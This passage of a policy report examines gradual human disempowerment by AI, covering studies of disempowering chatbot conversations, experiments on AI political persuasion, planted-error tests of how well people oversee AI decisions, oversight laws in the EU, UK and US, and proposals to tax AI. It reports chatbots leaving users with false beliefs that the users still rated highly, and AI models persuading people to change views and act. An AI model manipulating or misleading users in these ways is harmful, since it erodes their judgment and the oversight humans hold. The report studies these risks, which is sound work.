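Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They even rated conversations above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, though not when they had acted against their values and regretted it. These ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on what people prefer. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers left the rate of such replies about the same, so Anthropic's training signal did little to either encourage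 or prevent disempowerment on these prompts.

By contrast, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by Google researchers of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, found that they consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency. These gains often outweighed their worries about accuracy. Both findings could be right, since someone can feel more capable while believing more false things. A sample of 51 people is also too small to reveal much about a pattern that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

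The connection to society-wide disempowerment is a conjecture. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win by costing less, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work would drift away from what people want. The study has no data on such teams. Its measure also suits private life better than the economy. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude's use but scores very low on this measure, partly because handing over technical work doesn't count as disempowerment under the definition. A firm could therefore delegate nearly all its engineering to Claude and still score low.

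Anthropic also studied its own product, with its own models as judges, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the conversations are private. The results are unflattering to the company, which is some reason to trust them, but they cover only one week and one assistant. The researchers published their rating instructions, so OpenAI or Google could apply them to their own chatbots now. A regulator with the power to demand company records could require the same ratings every month from every large provider and check a sample itself. It would need to keep the judging model fixed, since a new one could change the rates even if people used AI in the same way.

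### How far can a chatbot move someone?

Kulveit and colleagues also asked for tests of whether advanced AI can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. Researchers have tested persuasion the most rigorously of the three, because they can randomly assign people to talk to an AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with an AI instructed to argue one side, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points more than the control. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word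 message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The experiments suggest that a developer can't infer persuasiveness from a model's size. Training a model with ten times the computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, with different later training, differed by 3.5. Developers would therefore have to test each update. Training a small, freely available model to be more persuasive raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an older GPT-4o. Testing at the large companies would miss models like that one. Instructions to pack the conversation with facts worked best, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

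AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, so a release test that measured only opinions could miss the models that are best at getting people to act. However, participants were paid to talk to the AI, and signing a petition takes fairly little effort.

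A large effect also doesn't necessarily mean disempowerment. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, someone who acts on a belief they already hold has not been disempowered. The worry is that one company or government could choose the causes, moving millions of people to act on whichever of their existing beliefs suited it. Each person might act sincerely while the overall result reflected someone else's priorities. Neither experiment measured this kind of influence.

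Outsiders can run these tests without a developer's help. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited people online to compare models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and one part also included short videos of human advocates. The UK government's AI Security Institute took part in both British studies. There seems to be no score that would make anyone hold back a release.

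### Planting errors to see who notices

Supervision at work is easier to test than private conversation because a tester can plant cases with known right answers, as the regulator would under the hypothetical insurance rule. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests the same test for human overseers of AI. Airports already do something similar, using software to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

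Suppose a bank's credit staff review an AI system's loan recommendations, and over several months an auditor slips 200 wrong ones into their queue, such as a refusal based on reading an income of £41,000 as £14,000. If the staff overturn 60 of them, their detection rate is 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and the staff's true rate for errors of this kind is probably between 24% and 36%. That is precise enough to show that they miss most of these errors, but not to tell whether a new training course has raised the rate to 33%. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be about 13 points.

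The auditor also has to count how often staff overturn correct recommendations, because people who overturned 30% of all recommendations at random would catch about 30% of the errors. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes and be nearly as rare. If one file in 20 contains a planted error when normally one in 500 contains a real one, staff may get more practice at spotting errors during the test than in the rest of the year.

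An employer could run this test without anyone's permission. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already lists a similar one, "mystery shopping", as an option to consider in its *Human review* guidance. In this test, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. The ICO's firmer expectations include logging every AI decision that a reviewer overrides, with reasons, and keeping caseloads manageable. Such checks are needed, since the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who rejected low-scoring candidates with a click, based on an automated score, while weighing up the successful candidates properly.

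### How well do people supervise AI?

Several experiments have planted errors for reviewers to catch, and the reviewers generally did badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but it did not prevent a large drop. A hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong that often, so the exact figures don't carry over to practice.

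People's confidence is a poor guide to how closely they are supervising an AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed a defect when an automatic check failed, but when the defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". An employer will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they review carefully, and building better automatic checks may improve oversight more than urging people to concentrate.

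The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Passi, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh suggest that developers add deliberate pauses at important steps, and that employers rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes teaching people by letting AI mistakes fool them in a safe setting, though he says this is untested for AI. Planted errors could both give staff practice and test whether the practice works.

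Even fairly alert reviewers can make decisions worse. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates checked 10,000 AI decisions, 200 of them wrong, they would catch 88 errors and object to 980 correct decisions. If they overturned everything they objected to, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 200 to 1,092.

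This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to preserve human influence through review. An employer that cares only about accuracy would have good reason to remove these reviewers, and the reason gets stronger as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch but can wrongly overturn just as many correct decisions. Keeping them would mean accepting worse decisions so that people can still change them. Reviewers could avoid this trade-off by looking only at cases where they have information the AI lacks, or by getting a second opinion before overturning a decision.

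### When the reviewer notices and nothing happens

According to a reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, planted errors mostly test for the failures that are easiest to anticipate, and miss the institutional incentives that make oversight fail when it could have succeeded. Staff may spot a problem, for example, but their organisation may respond slowly, or refuse to respond because it fears liability.

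*EduPanel* suggests that even a single person can notice a problem and not act on it. Experts could often tell good AI output from bad, but they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right, so this ability made little difference to their final ratings.

The bank's auditor could extend the test by tracking what happens after staff catch a planted error. Suppose that, of the 60 errors staff caught, 40 reached a manager and the bank corrected 24 within a month. The bank would then have corrected 12% of all the planted errors in that time, although staff caught 30%. This would show whether the bank is slow to act, but probably not whether it fears liability, because no real customer could sue over a planted error. To detect that fear, the auditor would need records of real complaints, including how long the bank took to answer them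 and whether it changed the system afterwards.

The bank also has a reason not to run the test, since anyone who took it to court could use a document showing that its staff miss 70% of errors. So employers, though best placed to start this testing, are not the most likely to do it. A regulator could solve this by running the test itself, or by making compliance with a legal duty of human oversight depend on the share of errors staff catch instead of on a signature.

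The table lists the verdicts and who could start now. The planted-error test has only one verdict because it was not in the January 2025 paper.

| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Who could start now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of persuasion and emotional influence | Aspiration | Partly specified | Developers before each release; government institutes and academics after it | A score that would hold back a release, and equally rigorous tests of emotional influence |
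| Monitoring deployed systems' influence on users | Aspiration | Partly specified | Developers; regulators that can demand records | Outside access, and a commitment to change the system if rates rise |
| Tracking people's relationships with AI | Aspiration | Partly specified | Developers | Comparable figures from several companies, and a use for them |
| Planted-error tests of human reviewers | Not proposed | Actionable | Employers, auditors and regulators | Evidence that institutions act on what reviewers find |

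## Can law limit what is handed over to AI?

Several laws already require that a person be able to overrule an AI system, but they set few requirements for how often that person must catch its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues proposed laws that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in particular domains, and bar AI from owning assets or taking part in markets. Each proposal now has some counterpart in law. Most of these laws apply to one decision or one AI system at a time, whereas gradual disempowerment comes from the combined effect of many permitted handovers.

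### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI, and its strictest general duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

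Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Reviewers who missed most planted errors in experiments could probably have met its requirements, because they had the authority to disagree, even if they didn't use it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on CCTV to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 30% of false matches, 49% would get past both (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% for one reviewer. The benefit would be smaller if both trusted the same confidence score on the screen. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

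Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

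Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely. The exemption may matter less than it appears to, because few companies will want to keep the same system for years while AI improves this fast. But it gives them a reason to install systems early.

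Developers can also argue that a system isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers declare this themselves if the system meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. Another firm, Gowling WLG, calls the exemption narrow and says developers must document their reasons.

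The missing test would be fairly easy to add. The AI Act already requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 14, and those guidelines could recommend planting errors and reporting the share that overseers catch. They would not be legally binding, but a national regulator could use them to judge whether oversight was "effective".

### When does a human decision count as human?

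Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". There are exceptions when the automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve", but courts have not accepted this.

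In the Netherlands, four Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four (Turki 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's highest court went further in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

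These rulings come closer to measuring influence than Article 14 does, because the judges considered what reviewers could actually change. But the rulings came years after the decisions at issue, and only because individuals sued. Drivers also needed Uber's records, which they obtained through their GDPR right of access.

The European Commission proposed weakening both protections in November 2025. A driver can now argue that automation wasn't necessary because a person could have made the decision equally well, but under the proposal that argument would no longer be enough by itself. Employers could also resist workers' requests for data for purposes other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. Turki reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to past cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. The institute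 represents workers' interests, but its reading of the burden of proof seems right, since a driver who can't see the records can't show that the reviewer ignored them.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since their first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish. The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits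 most solely automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

California's privacy agency defines what counts as a human decision in its regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses must comply with the main duties from January 2027. People will be able to learn how a business used AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and in many cases to opt out. A business avoids these duties if a person knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer could get good evidence of whether its staff analyse the output by planting errors in it, but the rules don't require it to check.

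### Keeping AI out of a profession

Lawmakers can limit AI autonomy most easily in professions that already require a licence. Since 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse health cover on the grounds that a treatment is medically unnecessary. That same year, Illinois banned AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients and from making therapeutic decisions on its own, though therapists there may still use it for paperwork.

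The Illinois ban covers services offered as therapy, but much of what worried the state happens elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* found that some people already use Claude as a substitute therapist, although Anthropic sells it as a general assistant. A ban on AI therapy can keep a clinic from replacing its therapists with AI. It doesn't stop clients from leaving for a chatbot that isn't sold as a therapist. Such a ban may still be worthwhile, because people who want a human therapist can find one, but it doesn't keep therapy under human control.

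### Can AI own anything?

American states have begun to pass laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that allows people and companies to own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and both laws also deny personhood to animals and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or financial accounts, or from serving as a company's director or manager.

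No American court treats AI as a legal person, so these laws mostly guard against a future change. They also do little to limit what AI controls. A company can own property while an AI system decides what to do with it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may let people set up a company whose founding agreement binds it to follow software's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. If AI managers were banned, a human manager could still do whatever the software recommended. Software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can also spend the money, regardless of who legally owns it.

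If an AI system can't own assets, a person or company must own them, and a court can pursue that owner for debts and damages. Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood therefore help keep owners accountable, even if they don't preserve human influence.

Barring AI from markets would be very disruptive because software already places most orders for American shares. Financial regulators have instead limited how much damage the software can do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The Commission later fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. The checks preserve people's ability to stop trading but still let software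 decide what to buy.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the lower of the two for smaller firms | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | National data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; amendment under negotiation |
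| California's rules on automated decisions | State privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Main duties apply from January 2027 |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | State professional regulator | $10,000 per violation | In force |
| Idaho's and Utah's personhood laws | Courts and public bodies, which must not recognise AI as a person | None | In force |

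Chapter XII of the AI Act, reproduced with its amended penalty rules on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the fines. Member states write the detailed rules and must report their fines to the Commission every year, so from 2028 outsiders should be able to see whether anyone enforces Article 14.

### A bank that obeys every rule

Suppose that a European bank hands four tasks to AI over four years. A person with proper authority remains in charge of each.

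| Year | What AI takes over | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoring loan applications | A trained credit officer decides each one |
| 2 | Choosing which customers to invite to apply | A manager approves the monthly budget |
| 3 | Proposing lending targets for each town, and which branches to close | The board votes |
| 4 | Setting credit officers' workloads and drafting their appraisals | Their manager signs |

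The bank serves a region of 100,000 adults. In the fifth year, the system invites 20,000 of them to apply for loans, and almost nobody applies without an invitation. Of the 10,000 who apply, the scoring system recommends refusing 4,000, and the credit officers overturn 400 of those recommendations. A person has made a real decision in all 10,000 cases. If an auditor planted errors and the officers caught 90% of them, the bank would deserve its good report.

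But the officers changed the outcome for 400 people, or 0.4% of the adults in the region, while the invitation system effectively determined the outcome for 80,000 who never applied and so have no refusal to appeal.

Now a new chief executive wants to double lending in the region's poorest town. The officers can't do it, because the branch there has closed and hardly anyone in the town applies. The lending targets come from a model trained on the bank's past lending, and the staff who used to write lending policy left in the third year. The software supplier can change the targets for a fee, but that would take nine months. The board has full formal authority over the bank but cannot change who gets its loans in any reasonable time.

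European law would cover some of this. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Gowling WLG describes them, would treat interconnected AI systems as a single system when deciding whether they are high-risk, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules. Freshfields notes that this also applies to AI agents that coordinate with each other, except for genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work. A regulator might therefore treat the invitation and scoring systems as one. It would have more trouble including branch closures, which are not on the high-risk list. Even a combined assessment would cover the risks to people's health, safety and rights, but not whether the bank could still run without the systems.

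Another European law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, does require something like that. Since January 2025, banks have had to plan how they would leave the technology suppliers they depend on for critical functions, and to consider whether they rely too heavily on any one of them. The law aims to keep banks running if a supplier fails, so a bank can comply by arranging to replace one AI supplier with another, which would not preserve human influence. But legislators could extend the law to require banks to show, using the random reversal drill described earlier, that their own staff can change important AI decisions. Bank supervisors could then check the results during their ordinary inspections. Of the possible amendments to existing law, this one comes closest to dealing with accumulated delegation, at least in one industry.

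### What employers did with New York's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law of this kind. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law doesn't require human oversight. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so one unaudited tool could in theory cost an employer about $550,000 a year.

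In a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a hiring tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and one that says its recruiters consider the score among many other factors has no duty to publish anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

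The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about the law, three quarters never reached the department.

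The size of the fine hardly mattered because employers had little reason to expect one. The exemption for tools that merely assist a person is a bigger warning for the oversight laws, since California's rules and the AI Act have similar exemptions. An employer can qualify for such an exemption by giving recruiters a real say in hiring or, more easily, by overstating their role.

### Why the limits may be temporary

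The incentive to get around a rule grows with the value the rule sacrifices. Kulveit and colleagues expected this sort of behaviour, so they called such limits stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

Suppose that a European company with a turnover of €1 billion needs 200 reviewers to oversee its AI properly, at a cost of €12 million a year. The maximum fine under the AI Act for failing to do so is 3% of turnover, or €30 million. Even if discovery always led to the maximum fine, cheating would save the company money if the yearly chance of discovery was below 40% (12 ÷ 30). If AI then improves, and the delays caused by human review start to cost the company another €12 million a year in lost business, that threshold rises to 80%, even though the law and the regulator haven't changed. Companies also obey laws for reasons other than fines, including reputation and the consciences of their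 staff, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on those to make up the difference.

Competition between countries adds to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues worried that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore thought the limits would depend on international coordination. The AI Act deals with part of this by covering foreign developers whose systems' output is used in the EU, so a company that moves to Singapore but sells to Germans must still comply with Article 14. But outside the EU, in Brazil for example, a European manufacturer that pays for oversight still has to compete with manufacturers that don't.

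Some rules have held for decades under similar pressure. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, and manufacturers have studied how to do it on long flights. Yet regulators worldwide still require two on large passenger jets, and in 2025 a study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that single-pilot flying could not yet be shown to be as safe. Inspectors can count pilots, and countries can refuse entry to foreign airlines that don't comply, so nobody gains much by abandoning the rule. Pilots must also regularly handle simulated emergencies to keep flying, which is a form of planted-error test.

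Even so, automation has taken over much of what the crew did. In the 1950s a long flight might have had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s new airliners needed only the pilots, and eliminating each of the other jobs was lawful. The two-pilot rule has kept someone able to take over the aircraft, but it did not protect the other jobs and was not intended to.

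The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. This made joining more attractive, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. Industry had also found substitutes, so the ban cost much less than companies had feared. Human judgment has no such convenient substitute, and a country would find it much harder to tell whether an imported product came from a company that people still control.

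Arms control is the closest precedent for limits between rivals, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* is cautious about applying it to AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead on AI. Nuclear weapons also need large physical facilities, which makes them easier to inspect than AI, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear treaties can also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, did in February 2026. The paper suggests that confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI, may be more realistic for now than agreed limits.

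The United States and China have reached one agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, but neither government seems to want a machine to make that decision, so they give up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

These cases fit the warning about sacrificed value, and they also suggest where limits might last. At £30 an hour, ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs about £5, which is trivial beside a £300,000 mortgage but a quarter of the price of a £20 purchase. Human oversight is affordable for decisions that are few and large, such as criminal sentences, mergers or the use of force, and regulators can inspect a good share of them. Law could probably keep people in charge of these decisions for a long time. Oversight is expensive for the millions of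 small choices that make up most of an economy, and companies may tolerate no more than a reversal drill on a random sample of them.

| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Partly specified | Partly specified | A required test of whether overseers catch errors, and a duty that covers accumulated delegation |
| Limits on AI autonomy in particular domains | Partly specified | Actionable where a licensing body already tests people's skills, as in aviation; partly specified elsewhere | Coverage of general-purpose AI that people use for the same purpose |
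| Bars on AI owning assets or taking part in markets | Partly specified | Partly specified | A rule about who controls assets as well as who owns them, and a test of it |

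## Can taxes, subsidies or worker-complementing AI keep people economically influential?

Unlike legal limits, taxes change the cost of AI, and they raise money that a government could spend on people. Kulveit and colleagues proposed progressive taxes, which would take a larger share from AI companies that earn more, but they didn't suggest any rates or name the sectors where the money would subsidise human participation.

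The fiscal case for taxing AI is fairly simple. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, while OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. If AI replaced many workers, GDP could grow while government revenue shrank. It is harder to show that a tax would preserve people's influence as well as their incomes.

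### A tax on tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), proposes one of the most detailed designs, a percentage tax on what AI companies bill for tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud provider whose computers ran the model would check the token count and report the tax due. Only AI companies above a revenue threshold would pay.

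The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece could tax its residents' use of an American model, and the company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres. Irwin and colleagues claim that this would help countries without their own AI companies, and that the tax would be easier to enforce than other automation taxes and do less harm to innovation.

An AI company taxed by the token would have good reason to under-report its tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and many models also generate reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. The cloud provider would therefore compare the reported count with its own records. If that check failed, the company would owe a standard amount for its type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, setting official "norm prices" for tax purposes so that companies can't pretend to have sold it cheaply.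 As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the record checks or the standard amounts. For now, governments would need the intrusive audits, which companies would resist to protect their intellectual property.

They also admit that a company could avoid the tax by running an openly available model on its own computers, where no cloud provider would count the tokens. Their suggested remedy, an international register of advanced chips, doesn't exist. They take seriously the objections that AI companies might move abroad, that higher prices might slow useful adoption, and that the United States might threaten tariffs, as it did over European taxes on digital services.

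The exemption for business use looks like a bigger weakness than any of these. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The economic reason for this is sound. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that taxes on the inputs to AI raise costs at every stage of production and end up as a hidden, arbitrary tax on finished goods. But companies usually replace staff by buying AI for their own use. An insurer that replaced its claims department with an AI service would pay no token tax, so the tax would not reduce its incentive to do so.

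### What happens when AI gets cheaper

A government could instead charge a fixed amount per token. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. As token prices fall, a fixed tax would still raise the same amount per token, while a percentage tax would raise less.

Suppose AI of a given quality costs $5 per million tokens this year, its price falls by 90% a year, and customers use five times as many tokens each year, whatever the tax. A fixed levy of 50 cents per million tokens and a 10% tax would collect the same amount this year.

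| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, before tax | $5.00 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Tokens sold | 200 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| Sales, before tax | $1 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| Fixed levy as a share of the price | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| Revenue from the fixed levy | $100 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Revenue from the 10% tax | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

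The $2.5 billion figure is too high, because by the third year the levy would make tokens eleven times as expensive and customers would surely buy fewer. A developer could also redesign its tokens to cover twice as much text each, which would halve the levy. The percentage tax avoids both problems but raises less each year, unless customers spend more in total by using far more AI or switching to better, more expensive models.

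Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because a developer could halve the computation behind 1,000 tokens, and so halve a computation tax, while displacing just as much human work. But their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass on its savings. Their argument supports a fixed levy per token instead.

Neither version would protect many jobs. If a person charges $20 for a task that takes a million tokens, AI would do it for $5.50 in the first year under either tax. By the third year, it would cost 55 cents with the levy and 5.5 cents with the percentage tax. To raise AI's price to $20 that year, the government would need a tax of about 400 times the price of the tokens.

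### What legislators and AI companies have proposed

A draft by the US senator Brian Schatz may be the closest match to the January 2025 proposal. In March, Kumaresan (2026) reported in *AI Tax Coming?* that the draft combined a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue with federal support for state and local governments to hire people whose jobs had disappeared.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August, would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was higher. Casar told the New York Times that using two measures would stop companies from gaming the tax, according to TaxProf Blog. But both are percentages of money, so both would shrink as prices fell. For openly available models, the bill would tax the company that deploys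 one to cut its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). This rule covers the staff replacement that the Oxford proposal exempts, but tax inspectors would have to establish why a company had adopted a model.

The tax rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The programme could be unstable, because if it created enough jobs to lower unemployment, the tax rate would fall and so would the money for those jobs.

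A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public part ownership of the AI industry through a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The resulting fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support services such as health care, as Mollenkamp explains in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Neither bill appears to have left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

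Some AI executives also favour redistribution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Amodei has also proposed tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). These suggestions are easy to make while nobody has to vote on them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the actual proposals in Congress.

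A tax on AI services would raise only small sums so far. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the AI economy included $164 billion of AI services in 2025. A 3% tax on that would have raised about $4.9 billion, enough to employ just under 100,000 people at $50,000 each in a country with a labour force of about 170 million. The industry is growing fast, so the tax could soon pay for several times as many jobs. But a 3% tax would barely affect employers' choices. An insurer that could replace a $10 million department with a $200,000 AI service would pay only $6,000 in tax.

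A subsidy meant to preserve people's influence might also go to different jobs. Building houses and caring for children are useful, but they give workers little say over what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its people. By that reasoning, human police officers, soldiers, judges and journalists may have the strongest claim to a subsidy. None of these bills appears designed for that aim.

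### A state that lives on AI

Suppose the government used a much larger tax to pay every citizen a comfortable income. People could then live without wages, but the government would no longer depend on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost their leverage over it. This is their main example of burden shifting.

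Their precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. They argue that people who pay little tax engage less in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, but their tax would give governments this kind of income. Their only reply is that governments should pass the tax before losing the incentive to do so. They also claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Saudis live fairly well but have little influence in a country with no elected national parliament, so Saudi Arabia better illustrates relative disempowerment.

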